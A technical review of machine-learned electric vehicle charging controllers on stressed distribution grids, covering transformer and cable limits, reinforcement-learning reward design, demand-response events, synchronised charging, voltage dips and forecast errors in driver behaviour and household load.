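# Reliability and assurance of machine-learned EV charging controllers on stressed power grids

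## What does a learned charging controller do, and what does grid stress ask of it?

An electric vehicle (EV) charging controller is software that decides when each plugged-in car charges and how much power it may draw. Most controllers follow rules or calculations that an engineer wrote. A learned controller bases at least some of its decisions on a model fitted to data, usually a neural network trained in a simulator. Cars tend to stay parked for longer than they need to charge, so a controller can move charging away from the hours when the distribution network (the local wires and transformers between the transmission grid and customers) is busiest. Control is most useful during those hours, but a bad command then can also overheat equipment or cut off power to a street.

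According to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026*, the world had about 76 million electric cars and vans in 2025, and electric cars made up a quarter of that year's new car sales but only about 5% of cars on the road. Owners do almost three-quarters of their charging at home or at work, so much of the new load falls on small transformers that also serve households.

It is less clear how much of this charging is managed, partly because the term covers two practices. In passive managed charging, the driver responds to a cheap night rate or a rebate. In active managed charging, a utility or another company controls the charging directly. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the source of these definitions, found 81 programmes in 28 US states, according to its slides in *Managed Charging* (2026) from NARUC, the association of US state utility regulators. The Electric Power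 Research Institute, a power-industry research body, estimated that both kinds together cover about 1.2 million US vehicles, or 23.5%, in a presentation in NARUC's *How Electric Vehicles Can Support Load Growth and Affordability* (2026). That percentage implies a fleet of about 5 million, but Center for Sustainable Energy's *The State of Electric Vehicle Adoption in the U.S.* gives over 7.3 million plug-in vehicles at the end of 2025, which would reduce the share to about 16%. Britain has a larger single example of active managed charging in Octopus Energy, the country's biggest electricity retailer, which told the same NARUC workshop that it controls charging for more than 350,000 customers, half of those eligible.

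### From the server to the car

*Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that began operating in a California Institute of Technology car park in 2016 and whose commercial offshoot runs over 100 similar sites. A charging command starts with the driver, who plugs in, scans a code and enters a departure time and the energy wanted. Until then the car gets only 8 amps, and if the driver hasn't entered these details within 15 minutes, the charger stops.

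A cloud server then computes a charging schedule for every car on the site. It recomputes the schedule whenever a car arrives or leaves, a driver changes a request, or the utility calls for demand response (a cut or shift in consumption), and otherwise about every five minutes. The server sends the new current limits over a cellular link to an industrial computer in the garage, which relays them to the chargers by short-range radio. Each charger passes its limit to the car as a "pilot signal" along the charging cable.

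The pilot signal sets only the maximum current. The car's battery management system sets the actual current, which may be far lower because the battery is nearly full or the car cannot charge that fast. The charger cannot distinguish these cases because the signalling standard (J1772) does not report the battery's state of charge. The controller also cannot command every current below the maximum. The standard allows nothing between 0 and 6 amps, and one manufacturer's 32-amp chargers accept only 0, 8, 16, 24 and 32, so a scheduled 20 amps has to be changed to 16 or 24. Sensors measure the current the cars draw, and the next schedule corrects for the difference.

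Several parties share responsibility along this route. The driver is responsible for plugging in and for the information in the app, which Lee and colleagues found can be highly inaccurate. The charge point operator, which runs the chargers, is responsible for the command. An aggregator, which pools many cars and sells their flexibility to electricity markets, may take over that job. IEA's *Vehicle-to-grid technology* (2026) reports that aggregators run most of the back-end servers in current commercial offers. The distribution network company owns the street's transformer and cables and says how much they can carry. The transmission operator balances supply and demand nationally and usually works through the others. *Power to the people* (Burnett, 2026) reports that Britain's transmission operator, NESO, partnered with the electricity supplier Ovo and the charger maker Ohme in a trial to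 shift home charging.

*Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa et al., 2026) models a charging set-up in which the hardware enforces the current limit of each port and each station but not the limit of the transformer upstream. Only the software keeps charging within that limit. Networks do have fuses, but a blown fuse disconnects the homes along with the chargers.

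### Which limits bind, and how fast

A transformer fails slowly. Current heats its windings, and heat breaks down their insulation. What counts is the temperature of the hottest spot, which is hard to measure, so engineers estimate it from the oil temperature and the load. The American loading standard takes 110 °C as the reference for normal ageing, as *A Thermal-Electrical Co-Optimization Framework for Active Distribution Grids* (2026) sets out. *Stochastic framework for scheduling preemptive upgrades of distribution transformers* (2025) writes the ageing rate relative to normal as

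$$e^{-15000\left(\frac{1}{T}-\frac{1}{383}\right)}$$

with the temperature $T$ in kelvin (383 K is 110 °C). At 120 °C the insulation ages 2.7 times as fast as normal, and at 130 °C seven times as fast.

The same paper fits a cooling constant to a small 25 kVA unit, which implies that the hot spot completes about two-thirds of its temperature change within some 20 minutes of a change in load. That is probably too quick for most street transformers. The fit also puts a fully loaded unit only about 16 °C above the surrounding air, far less than loading guides assume. The international model in *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics* (2025) uses separate time constants for winding and oil, which for distribution transformers are usually a few minutes and about three hours, respectively. A transformer can therefore tolerate a single quarter-hour of overload.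 Loading guides permit short, moderate overloads, as Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues note, but the same overload every evening for years wears out the insulation early.

Cables also fail by heating. A buried cable takes hours to warm through, but its fuse or breaker may allow a slight overload for an hour or more and a severe one for only seconds. The Caltech garage feeds groups of eight 32-amp chargers from single 80-amp lines, so eight cars charging at full speed would draw 3.2 times a line's rating. A site's total power can also be within its limit while one phase is overloaded, because chargers may be spread unevenly across the three phases that most grids use. In that garage, one pair of phases has 26 chargers and each of the other two pairs has 14.

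Current through a wire lowers the voltage at the far end as soon as it flows, so the last house on a long line can fall below its permitted voltage while the transformer still has spare capacity. Yu, Yang and Wang (2025), in *The impact of large-scale EV charging on the real-time operation*, cite findings that a fully electric car fleet can shift voltages on household-level networks by 10–15% of nominal, compared with 2–5% on the medium-voltage lines above them. European rules generally allow a deviation of 10%. During a grid fault, a drop to 30% of normal voltage or below can make cars stop charging for 2 to 10 seconds, whatever the server has commanded.

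The last limit concerns the whole power system. Grid frequency falls within seconds when demand suddenly exceeds supply. If all 350,000 of Octopus's managed customers began to draw 7 kW at once, they would add about 2.5 GW, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. By contrast, a shortage of generating capacity builds over hours, and utilities can often forecast it. The US utility Xcel Energy gives vehicle fleet owners a day's notice of its critical-price periods, which last four hours and come fewer than 15 times a year.

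A controller that decides every 5 or 15 minutes is therefore fast enough to manage heat. It can keep the voltage up only by planning ahead, because it would detect a dip too late to prevent it. Frequency support has to come from something faster, such as an automatic response in the charger.

### Twenty chargers on a 42 kW transformer

At the smaller of the two sites simulated by Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, twenty public charging ports of about 11 kW each, 220 kW in all, share a transformer with nearby homes. The transformer's limit is 42 kW. Household load peaks near 55% of that, or about 23 kW, though on individual days the peak net of rooftop solar ranges from 29% to 79% of the limit. During a demand-response event, the limit drops to between 20.4 and 38 kW, depending on the day.

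The table shows the headroom for EV charging at four moments, which is the limit minus all other load. The 8 kW overnight household load and the 30 kW event are illustrative; the other inputs come from the study. The last column uses the 6-amp minimum, which is about 4.2 kW on these three-phase ports.

| Moment | Limit (kW) | Homes (kW) | Headroom (kW) | Cars at full 11 kW | Cars at the minimum |
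|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 42 | 8 | 34 | 3 | 8 |
| Evening peak | 42 | 23 | 19 | 1 | 4 |
| Evening peak, limit cut to 30 kW | 30 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Evening peak, deepest cut | 20.4 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty cars at once would be an unusually busy evening, since the simulated site sees between 6 and 21 sessions a day. Even if all twenty charged at the 6-amp minimum, they would draw 83 kW, twice the transformer's limit, so a controller would have to pause most of them and rotate which ones charge. In the bottom row, the homes alone exceed the limit, so no charging command can prevent the overload.

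### Rules, optimisers and learned policies

The simplest controllers are fixed rules. "Charge as fast as possible" gives every car full power on arrival, while round-robin charges cars in turns. In the example, the charge point operator buys electricity a day ahead and tries to use what it bought. If it has bought 33 kW for a quarter-hour, round-robin lets three cars charge at full speed, then gives other cars a turn. Neither rule takes the transformer into account, and at the evening peak those three cars and the homes add up to 56 kW on a 42 kW transformer.

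Model predictive control (MPC) uses forecasts for the next hours to find the schedule that best meets the operator's goal while keeping every interval within the stated limits. It carries out only the first step, then repeats the process with fresh data. The Caltech system works this way, and Lee and colleagues include the capacity of each transformer and breaker in the optimisation for each electrical phase. In their simulations on recorded charging sessions, it earned the operator 3.4 times the profit of uncontrolled charging. MPC needs each car's departure time and energy demand, but Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that operators of public chargers rarely know either.

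Reinforcement learning (RL) does its planning in advance, by trial and error in a simulator. Four terms describe it, and the 42 kW site gives each a concrete meaning:

- The state is everything that affects what happens next: the charge in each battery, departure times, household load, the transformer's limit. The controller observes only part of it. On this site it receives 68 numbers every 15 minutes, among them the time, the power bought, whether each port is empty, charging or full, and the household load at that moment. An estimate of present conditions like this last one is a nowcast, and the simulator supplies it without error.
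- The action is one number between 0 and 1 for each port, the fraction of its maximum current that the car may draw.
- The reward is the score for each step. Here it is $-(\min\{P^{\text{set}},P^{\text{pot}}\}-P^{\text{tot}})^2$, where $P^{\text{set}}$ is the power bought, $P^{\text{pot}}$ the most the connected cars could absorb and $P^{\text{tot}}$ the power they actually get. If the operator bought 19 kW and the cars take 15, the score is −16. Zero is perfect.
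- The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, in this case a neural network with 117,634 adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the total reward over a day stops improving.

One training run covers a million 15-minute steps, or more than ten thousand simulated days. After training, each decision takes a single pass through the network, and the whole controller runs in a fraction of a millisecond for twenty ports. It also needs no departure times, which is its main advantage over MPC at a public site.

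The reward formula has no term for transformer load. A policy that delivers all 33 kW bought for the evening peak earns the maximum reward, zero, while loading the 42 kW transformer to 56 kW. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues address this by training with separate constraints on transformer overload and poor service.

### Where the learning sits

"AI-controlled charging" can mean different things, and the damage a model's error can do depends on the model's role. In some systems, the learned model may only supply forecasts. Lee's group explored machine learning to predict what drivers would actually do, and left the commands to the optimiser. A bad prediction then produces a badly timed plan, but the optimiser still keeps charging within every limit it has been given, at least to the extent that its estimate of the other load is right.

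Learning may also tune a conventional controller, for example by choosing how much margin an MPC planner keeps below the transformer's limit. The planner still issues the commands, and the worst the learned component can do is choose the worst setting in the range the engineers allowed.

In other controllers, the network's output goes to the chargers as the command, and nothing in the network itself rules out a bad one. The controller on the 42 kW site is of this kind, though it resembles a tuned rule because its network adds a correction to the round-robin command. If the correction is capped at a quarter of a port's range, round-robin still mostly determines the command. The study's main runs allow a correction as large as the whole range, so the network can override round-robin entirely.

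Controllers of this last type are still mostly a research subject. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Management* (2025) found heavy reliance on simulation and limited real-world use. The millions of cars already under managed charging presumably rely mostly on tariffs, timers and optimisers.

### Reliability and assurance

Engineers call a system reliable if it does a stated job, under stated conditions, for a stated time. A charging controller's job has two halves, keeping the load within the grid's limits and getting drivers their energy, and a controller can do one perfectly by giving up on the other. In the 42 kW simulations, one policy trained with a method called constrained policy optimization never overloaded the transformer in 100 test days. It delivered 12 kWh a day, where round-robin delivered 123. (The study puts this down to how it configured the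 method.)

The stated conditions have to include the stressed hours, because averages hide failures in those hours. A controller that stays within the limit in 99% of a day's 96 quarter-hours can still overload the transformer about once a day, most likely at the evening peak.

Assurance is justified confidence that the controller will be reliable in use, based on evidence and an argument that the evidence applies to the real site. A clean test record provides only limited assurance. If a controller causes no overloads on 100 independent simulated days, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or eleven days a year, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes that days on the real street resemble the simulated ones.

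## How do learned controllers fail when demand peaks?

Some failures at peak demand come from how an individual controller was trained. Others appear only when thousands of chargers react to the same thing at once.

### Few stressed hours in the training data

Suppose the worst combination on the 42 kW site (a cold evening, a full car park and a reduced limit) happens on five evenings a year for two hours each time. That is 40 of the year's 35,040 quarter-hours, or 0.11%, so a training run of a million steps would contain about 1,100 of them. Many RL algorithms adjust the network using small random batches of past steps. Only about a quarter of 256-step batches would include any of these steps, so nearly all of the adjustments would be based on ordinary hours.

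During rare demand peaks, a learned controller's output is mostly extrapolation. Because more charging earns more reward on most evenings, the controller is likely to call for charging in unfamiliar conditions too. Developers can simulate stressed evenings more often than they occur, but they have to think of the combination of conditions beforehand. A controller trained mostly on emergencies may also charge too cautiously for the rest of the year.

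### A penalty puts a price on overload

The simplest way to account for the transformer's limit in training is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) over that limit. The policy will then overload the transformer whenever doing so adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

Suppose a controller's reward adds the 15 cents the operator earns on each kWh, then subtracts 40 cents for each kWh over the transformer's limit and 50 cents for each kWh a driver needed but didn't get. If a car leaves in an hour and the transformer has no headroom left, charging the car loses 25 cents per kWh and leaving it short loses 50, so training reinforces the overload.

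In this example, any penalty above 65 cents would remove the incentive. In practice, the developer has to know the largest gain that overload could bring, and that gain is likely to be highest at the peak, when the most drivers risk leaving without enough charge. If the penalty is very large, one overloaded step can outweigh all the reward the policy collects in the rest of the day, and training may produce a policy that charges very little.

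A penalty per kWh also doesn't reflect how much damage an overload is likely to do. At €0.40 per kWh, running 1 kW over the limit for five hours costs the same €2 as running 20 kW over for 15 minutes, but only the larger overload is likely to blow a fuse.

*Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (Ou, Razzaque and colleagues, 2026) shows how fixed reward weights set the exchange rates between objectives. Its reward for 25 workplace chargers penalises carbon emissions, discharged energy and average driver satisfaction below 80%. With the example weights, letting satisfaction slip to 70% reduces the reward by 5 points in a step, the same as emitting 1 kg of carbon dioxide. The reward has no term for transformer overload, yet overload stayed below 7 kWh in every scenario, compared with up to 1,093 kWh for uncontrolled charging.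 The low overload was presumably a side effect of the other terms, and it might not last if the cleanest hours coincided with the local peak.

### A limit that drops between two commands

During demand response, the limit itself moves. EV2Gym, the open-source simulator that Ou and colleagues used, represents an event as a temporary cut in transformer capacity, sometimes with almost no notice to the controller. It calculates the overload in each step as

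$$O_t=\max\bigl(0,\;P^{\text{site}}_t-(P^{\text{max}}-P^{\text{DR}}_t)\bigr)$$

where $P^{\text{site}}_t$ is the site's total load, $P^{\text{max}}$ the transformer's rating and $P^{\text{DR}}_t$ the size of the cut. The simulator records the excess but does nothing to prevent it.

On the 42 kW site, cars might be using all 19 kW of headroom at the evening peak when an event cuts the limit to 30 kW. Headroom falls to 7 kW at once, but the chargers follow their last command until the next one arrives, up to 15 minutes later, so the site runs 12 kW over its limit in the meantime. By contrast, Argonne National Laboratory's *PEV Charging Response Characterization for Grid Integration* (2025) found that the 25 car models tested followed a lowered limit within 1.5 seconds on average.

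A 15-minute overload does a transformer little harm, but a policy that doesn't receive the transformer's current limit as an input could continue the overload for the whole event. The inputs to the policy in Ou and colleagues' study include the building's load, renewable output, carbon forecasts and each car's battery level and departure time, but not that limit. When an event ends, the cars held back during it all need energy at the same time, so the load can jump above its earlier level.

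### A test at loads outside the training range

In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging*, Orfanoudakis, Oliehoek and colleagues (2025) tested how a policy performs under heavier load than it was trained on. They simulated a modified version of a standard test network with 34 buses (connection points where the simulator calculates voltage) and 150 chargers that can also discharge cars into the grid. They deliberately overloaded the network so that some voltages leave the permitted band of 0.95 to 1.05 times nominal even when no car is charging.

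Their starting point was TD3, a common RL algorithm. It trains one network to issue commands and two "critic" networks to estimate the future reward of a command, and it relies on the lower estimate to curb optimism. Ordinary TD3 has to work out from many samples that charging at a particular bus lowers the voltage there. The new version, PI-TD3, has the equations for voltage and battery charge built in. It takes a recorded stretch of loads, prices and arrivals, replays it with the policy's own commands, and maximises

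$$\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{j}R(s_{t+j},a_{t+j})+\gamma^{K}Q(s_{t+K},a_{t+K})$$

where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $Q$ is the critic's estimate of everything after step $K$. Because the equations are differentiable, the training program can calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the voltages over the next $K$ steps. Looking 20 steps ahead worked much better than 5 and about as well as 40. PI-TD3 reached a stable policy about four times faster than TD3.

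There were six baselines: charging as fast as possible, no charging, three ordinary RL algorithms (SAC, PPO and TD3), and an MPC optimiser with perfect knowledge of the future, which is impossible in practice but serves as a benchmark. The table gives averages over 50 scenarios of 300 fifteen-minute steps each. The summed violation is how far each bus's voltage was outside the band, added over all buses and steps, as a fraction of nominal voltage.

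| Controller | Steps with a violation | Summed violation | Driver satisfaction | Cost (€) | Energy discharged (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charging | 24.5 | 0.430 | 52.1% | 0 | 0 |
| As fast as possible | 36.5 | 0.790 | 100% | 2,545 | 0 |
| SAC | 25.6 | 0.458 | 57.7% | 291 | 18.9 |
| PPO | 27.7 | 0.505 | 69.4% | 905 | 1.8 |
| TD3 | 30.0 | 0.482 | 90.2% | 1,900 | 2.6 |
| PI-TD3 | 25.3 | 0.364 | 95.6% | 2,025 | 2.9 |
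| MPC with perfect foresight | 24.3 | 0.321 | 99.9% | 1,640 | 13.5 |

PI-TD3 caused hardly any violations beyond those the network already had, and by discharging cars it made violations shallower than with no charging. But compared with the optimiser, its summed violation was 13% higher, its cost 23% higher and its driver satisfaction about four points lower. The optimiser discharged almost five times as much energy, which suggests that much of its advantage came from using the cars as storage, which is easier with knowledge of future prices and loads. The paper's text gives PI-TD3 a lower cost than TD3, but its table shows a cost 7% higher.

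The gaps between the learned policies are less certain than they appear from the averages. PI-TD3's summed violation has a mean of 0.364 and a standard deviation of 0.586, so a few bad scenarios probably account for much of the total. If the runs were independent, PI-TD3's lead over TD3 would be about one standard error of the difference.

Orfanoudakis and colleagues trained PI-TD3 and TD3 only at nominal load, then tested them without retraining at 0.5 to 1.25 times that load. PI-TD3's total reward stayed close to the optimiser's except at the most extreme loads. PI-TD3 had fewer steps with violations than TD3, particularly as network stress increased, and kept driver satisfaction above 90% throughout. Driver satisfaction under TD3 was 5–15% lower as load rose.

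This is encouraging, but the test was mild. The nominal load already overloaded the network, so the policy had trained under stress, and the test raised the load by only a quarter. The charging patterns and the network appear to have stayed the same. The policy also received the exact load at every bus and each car's departure time, which operators of public chargers rarely have. In a larger trial with 500 chargers, PI-TD3 matched or slightly beat the optimiser. No policy can beat a true optimum with perfect foresight on the same objective, so the optimiser probably stopped short of the optimum or had a slightly different objective.

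### Many cars, one signal

A controller can stay within all its limits and still contribute to a new peak. Suppose 1,000 cars use 7 kW home chargers. Drivers get home at different times, and if a fifth of the cars charge at once, they draw 1.4 MW. But if a cheap rate begins at midnight and every car waits for it, all 1,000 start together and draw 7 MW. If each car needs 14 kWh, spreading the charging evenly from midnight to 7 a.m. would draw only 2 MW.

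Training can easily produce controllers that all charge at once. The simulator often contains a single site and a price that does not react to charging, so the best policy in it is to wait for the cheapest hour. If a thousand homes run copies of that policy, the same price produces much the same command in all of them.

The usual remedy is a random delay before each charger acts. Britain requires one in regulation 11 of the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*:

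- The charge point must by default delay each start of charging, and each increase or decrease in the charging rate, by a random time of up to 600 seconds, set to the nearest second.
- It must be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, with a maximum that can be changed remotely.
- The owner must be able to cancel the delay each time.
- The delay does not operate if the user has overridden it, if an equivalent random delay has already taken place, or if the charge point is providing "response DSR services", a form of demand response.

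The rules apply to charge points sold for private use at home or at work, according to the UK Government's *Regulations* guidance for sellers. The next table applies different delays to the 1,000 cars, which each charge for two hours.

| Longest random delay | Load added per minute | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 MW at once | 7 MW |
| 10 minutes (the British default) | 0.7 MW | 7 MW |
| 30 minutes (the required capability) | 0.23 MW | 7 MW |
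| 4 hours | 0.03 MW | 3.5 MW |
| 10 hours | 0.01 MW | 1.4 MW |

Spreading the cars' start times over ten minutes turns a sudden jump in demand into a ramp, which gives power stations and voltage equipment time to respond. But the street transformer still carries the full load once all the cars have started. Lowering that peak requires spreading the starts over longer than a typical charging session.

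The same regulations require pre-set charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8–11 a.m. and 4–10 p.m., though owners can change or remove them. If many owners kept a setting that began at 10 p.m., that setting would act as the common signal. The delay also applies to reductions in charging, so a command to relieve an overloaded transformer could take effect up to ten minutes late unless an exemption applied.

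### Restarting after an outage

A power cut can synchronise chargers without any price signal. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cars are charging when the power fails early in the evening. Over the next two hours, those cars gain no charge, and more drivers come home and plug in. If 500 cars are waiting when power returns, they draw 3.5 MW at once, on top of the demand from heating or air conditioning that has also been off. Engineers call this surge cold load pickup.

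Cars do little to stagger the return of charging demand after an outage. Argonne National Laboratory simulated an outage on 24 cars, waited until each had entered its low-power sleep mode, and then offered power again. All 24 resumed charging unaided. The test covered only one interruption, though, and in later tests some cars resumed only after someone had unplugged and reconnected them, so repeated outages might leave some cars uncharged.

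The British delay would spread the 3.5 MW over ten minutes. A learned controller would also face conditions its training may never have included, with nearly every port occupied, most batteries low and the evening half over.

### One vendor's error at every site

Independent errors largely cancel out. If each of 1,000 chargers has a 1% chance of wrongly charging at full power during the peak, about 10 will do so on a typical evening, adding 70 kW, and almost never more than 25. If the chargers all run the same software and the error is in that software, the average is the same, but there is now a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail together and add 7 MW. For example, a clock error in one update could move a whole fleet's charging from midnight to the evening peak.

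Learned controllers increase the risk of many sites failing together if a vendor trains one network and copies it to every site. The copies share weaknesses, and each retraining can introduce a new one at every site on the same day. Checking sites one at a time would not reveal how many could fail together.

### Chargers in voltage dips

A short circuit on a transmission line can pull voltage down across a region for a fraction of a second. The electronics in cars and chargers react to the dip long before the controller sends its next command. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, and WECC, its regional body for the west, have studied the effects mostly with measurements from outside laboratories.

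NERC's *Potential Bulk Power System Impact of Electric Vehicle Chargers* (2024) reports tests of two home chargers. A 7.4 kW unit kept charging through every reported voltage dip. A 2.2 kW unit, the kind that plugs into a household socket, kept charging when voltage dropped to half for 0.08 seconds. It stopped for 7 seconds when the same drop lasted 0.22 seconds, and for 32 seconds when voltage fell to a fifth of normal. NERC estimates that slow chargers of this kind make up about 85% of charging load at the evening peak. Only one such unit was tested, but if others behave the same way, a single fault could switch off much of that load and bring it back half a minute later.

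Other tests found more variety. PNNL, a US national laboratory, based its charger models on tests of six commercial cars. NERC describes six behaviours in those tests, ranging from almost no reduction in power to a complete stop with a gradual return. *Modeling of Electronic Loads for Planning Studies*, a presentation to a WECC meeting by Sundaresh and Mitra (2024), describes tests of two electric trucks on three chargers. Some combinations stayed off until someone reset them by hand, while others ramped back up on their own. The result depended on both the truck and the charger.

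The best response to a voltage dip differs by location. Where there are many air conditioners, a dip can stall their motors, which then draw heavy current and hold the voltage down. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) compared two cars in a simulated dip to half voltage. Nearby air conditioners recovered faster with the car that stopped drawing current at once than with the one that kept charging, which left its load on the line while they were restarting.

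Elsewhere, a mass stop can leave the voltage too high. NERC simulated a fault on the western US grid with EVs at 19% of summer load. The voltage ended up slightly too high if chargers stopped, but recovered a little more slowly if they kept charging. NERC therefore recommends that chargers generally ride through faults, and that any that must stop return to full power within a second of starting to recover. The British rule seems to cover such restarts too, and would spread them over ten minutes. Charger software therefore has to distinguish a long outage, which suits a slow, staggered return, from a brief dip, which suits a fast one.

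A voltage dip can also cause the site controller to mistake a tripped car for a fully charged one, since neither draws current. If the controller gives the tripped car's share to other cars without lowering the tripped car's limit, the site may exceed its own limit when that car starts charging again.

### The record so far

No well-documented case of automated charging making a grid emergency worse has come to light, but this is weak evidence that it is safe. NERC put charging at less than 1% of peak load on most North American grids in 2024, too little to stand out in a regional disturbance, and an overloaded street transformer rarely leads to a public investigation.

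The nearest real examples involve data centres. NERC found that a fault on a single 230 kV line led customers' equipment to disconnect about 1,500 MW at once, which grid operators had not anticipated. In another incident, PJM, a grid operator in the eastern US, lost 2,970 MW of data-centre load after a line failed. The loss raised the voltage, which led a further 1,099 MW to disconnect. Power Magazine attributes the pattern to companies copying the same design from site to site. The comparison is loose, because data centres are far larger than chargers and disconnect to protect their computers, but a design shared by many chargers would turn one fault into many simultaneous responses in the same way.

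## What happens when the forecasts are wrong or drivers change their habits?

Charging controllers commit to a schedule before the evening's conditions are known, so they rely on predictions. An optimiser such as model predictive control (MPC) uses explicit numerical forecasts, while a trained network's predictions are implicit in what it learned. For example, if most cars in the simulator stayed until 5 p.m., the trained policy will probably leave much of the charging until the afternoon. Both kinds of controller make poor decisions when driver behaviour or the weather differs from the predictions.

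The table gives an example error for each quantity a controller must predict. The household example uses the 42 kW site, where the homes' evening peak is about 23 kW on average and 33 kW on the worst day.

| Prediction | Example of an error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | The controller postpones the cars it has, then ten more arrive at 6 p.m. | Too many cars need the same headroom, and some leave short |
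| Departure time | A car needs 14 kWh from a 7 kW charger and should stay eight hours. Charging starts after six, and the driver leaves after seven | The car leaves with half its energy |
| Energy needed | The driver asks for 10 kWh but needs 20 | Charging stops halfway |
| Household load | The forecast is 23 kW and the homes draw 33 kW | Cars using the expected 19 kW of headroom overload the transformer by 10 kW |
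| Solar output | Clouds cut rooftop output from 10 kW to 2 kW | Headroom shrinks by 8 kW within minutes |
| Prices | The cheapest hour comes earlier than forecast | The bill rises, and controllers sharing the forecast all charge in the same wrong hour |

If a controller checks the transformer's spare capacity in every interval, errors in forecasting cars' behavior mostly leave drivers short of energy, while errors in forecasting household load and solar output overload the transformer. But if the controller learns late that a car is about to leave, it can only charge the car in the current hour, which may be the peak.

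The MPC in *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) doesn't predict when a car will arrive, because drivers vary too much. Once a car plugs in, the controller predicts its departure and energy need from the most similar past sessions at that house. If the car is still charging when it should already be full, the MPC schedules 3.7 kW for the next two hours. If the predicted departure was too late and a backup rule has forced charging, the MPC plans for two hours at maximum power. Both rules protect the driver, but they also turn a flexible load into a fixed one, at an hour that neither the driver nor the controller chose.

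### Stated and actual departures

Good evidence on drivers' errors comes from the Caltech garage and a second site at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which only employees can use. Lee, Li and Low (2019), in *ACN-Data*, compared what drivers entered in the app with what they did in December 2018. They also tested three ways of predicting the same quantities from past sessions. Their error measure for an actual value $x$ and a predicted value $\hat{x}$ is

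$$\frac{|x-\hat{x}|}{x+\hat{x}}\times 100\%$$

| Source of the prediction | Caltech: length of stay | Caltech: energy | JPL: length of stay | JPL: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's own entry | 25.8% | 27.6% | 18.6% | 26.9% |
| Average of the driver's past sessions | 20.4% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| Model fitted to all drivers | 16.6% | 17.3% | 12.5% | 13.7% |
| Model adjusted to each driver | 15.9% | 14.4% | 12.3% | 12.7% |

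These percentages understate the errors because the formula divides by the sum of the estimated and actual values. An error of 25.8% corresponds to a driver announcing eight hours and staying for 4.7, and an error of 27.6% to a driver asking for 20 kWh and taking 11.4. Even the best model's 15.9% is equivalent to predicting eight hours for a stay of 5.8.

The models treat each session as a noisy copy of one of a few typical patterns, such as arriving at 8 a.m. and leaving at 6 p.m. Given an arrival time, they estimate which patterns are likely and average the matching departures and energy needs. The individual version reweights the patterns for each driver, which requires a history of that driver's sessions. The test included only drivers with more than 20 sessions in two months. A public site with many one-time visitors would have to use the model of all drivers, or the app.

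Drivers have little reason to estimate their energy needs and departure times accurately, and some may misstate them because asking for more energy or an earlier departure can move a car up the queue. Li and Sun (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution-Aware Electric Vehicle Charging*, suggest that the errors may come from this kind of strategic behaviour, neglect of the app or simple mistakes. Lee and colleagues explored prices that reward accurate estimates.

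Such errors matter more when the operator has sized the site tightly. Lee, Li and Low found that 60 kW would have met all charging demand at Caltech on every day in the data if the controller had perfect knowledge of every session. Uncontrolled charging with the same capacity would have met all demand on 22% of days. The garage has 150 kW of capacity. An operator that bought a connection close to 60 kW would depend on accurate departure times, which drivers get wrong by hours.

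### Load forecasts in extreme weather

Forecasts of household load matter most on very cold or hot days, when the network has the least spare capacity. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) measured error as a multiple of the average error of a simple forecast that repeats past demand. The best combination of models scored 0.84 on days averaging below 15 °C and 0.48 on days above 35 °C. The study's explanation is that people switch heaters on and off at will, while summer demand in the study was low and steady. The result covers daily totals for homes in one warm city. A charging controller needs the load in each quarter-hour of the evening, which is harder to predict.

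Forecasts are far more accurate for a whole region than for a single household, because the errors of individual households largely cancel out. PJM's *System Operations Report* (2026) gives an average error of 1.73% over all hours of January 2026 and 1.87% at the daily peaks, in a month with severe cold. Weather and behaviour still caused errors on particular days. On 12 January, temperatures fell lower than expected and PJM's forecast was too low. On 20 January, which PJM's *Cold Weather Update* (2026) lists as the coldest morning of the cold spell, the forecast was too high because demand stayed low after a holiday.

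Winter Storm Fern caused larger forecast errors later in the month. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, demand on the peak day was about 10 GW lower than expected in both PJM and ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. ERCOT's *Post Event Report Winter Storm Fern* (2026) attributes part of the gap to cloud cover. *PJM: Energy use hits highs during recent freeze* (*Cape Gazette*, 2026) reports that temperatures in PJM's region were milder than forecast and that schools and offices closed. Large customers may also have cut their consumption, though Wood Mackenzie found mixed evidence.

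For a transmission operator, overestimating demand is safer than underestimating it, because the operator only pays for reserves it doesn't need. A charging controller that overestimates demand leaves cars waiting while the transformer has spare capacity. School and office closures can cause overestimates and underestimates at the same time, because they cut demand at workplaces and raise it on residential streets, where the regional total doesn't predict demand.

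Learned forecasters differ in how well they handle extreme events. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) compared models on Texas load. An LSTM, an older type of neural network for sequences, had an average error of 2.2% overall and 4.3% during extreme events. A Transformer, a newer type, had errors of 1.4% and 1.3%. The paper's new model combines two networks and adds a training penalty for forecasts that stray too far from the known curve relating temperature to demand. Its overall error was 1.18%.

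This test is easier than a charging controller's task because the models forecast only the next hour, cover a whole state, and were trained on data that included the catastrophic Texas storm of February 2021. In California, *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) found that the average error of forecasts up to 48 hours ahead was only 3.4% higher than usual in hours above 30 °C. So extreme weather doesn't always make forecasts much worse, and heat seems to do less harm than cold in these studies.

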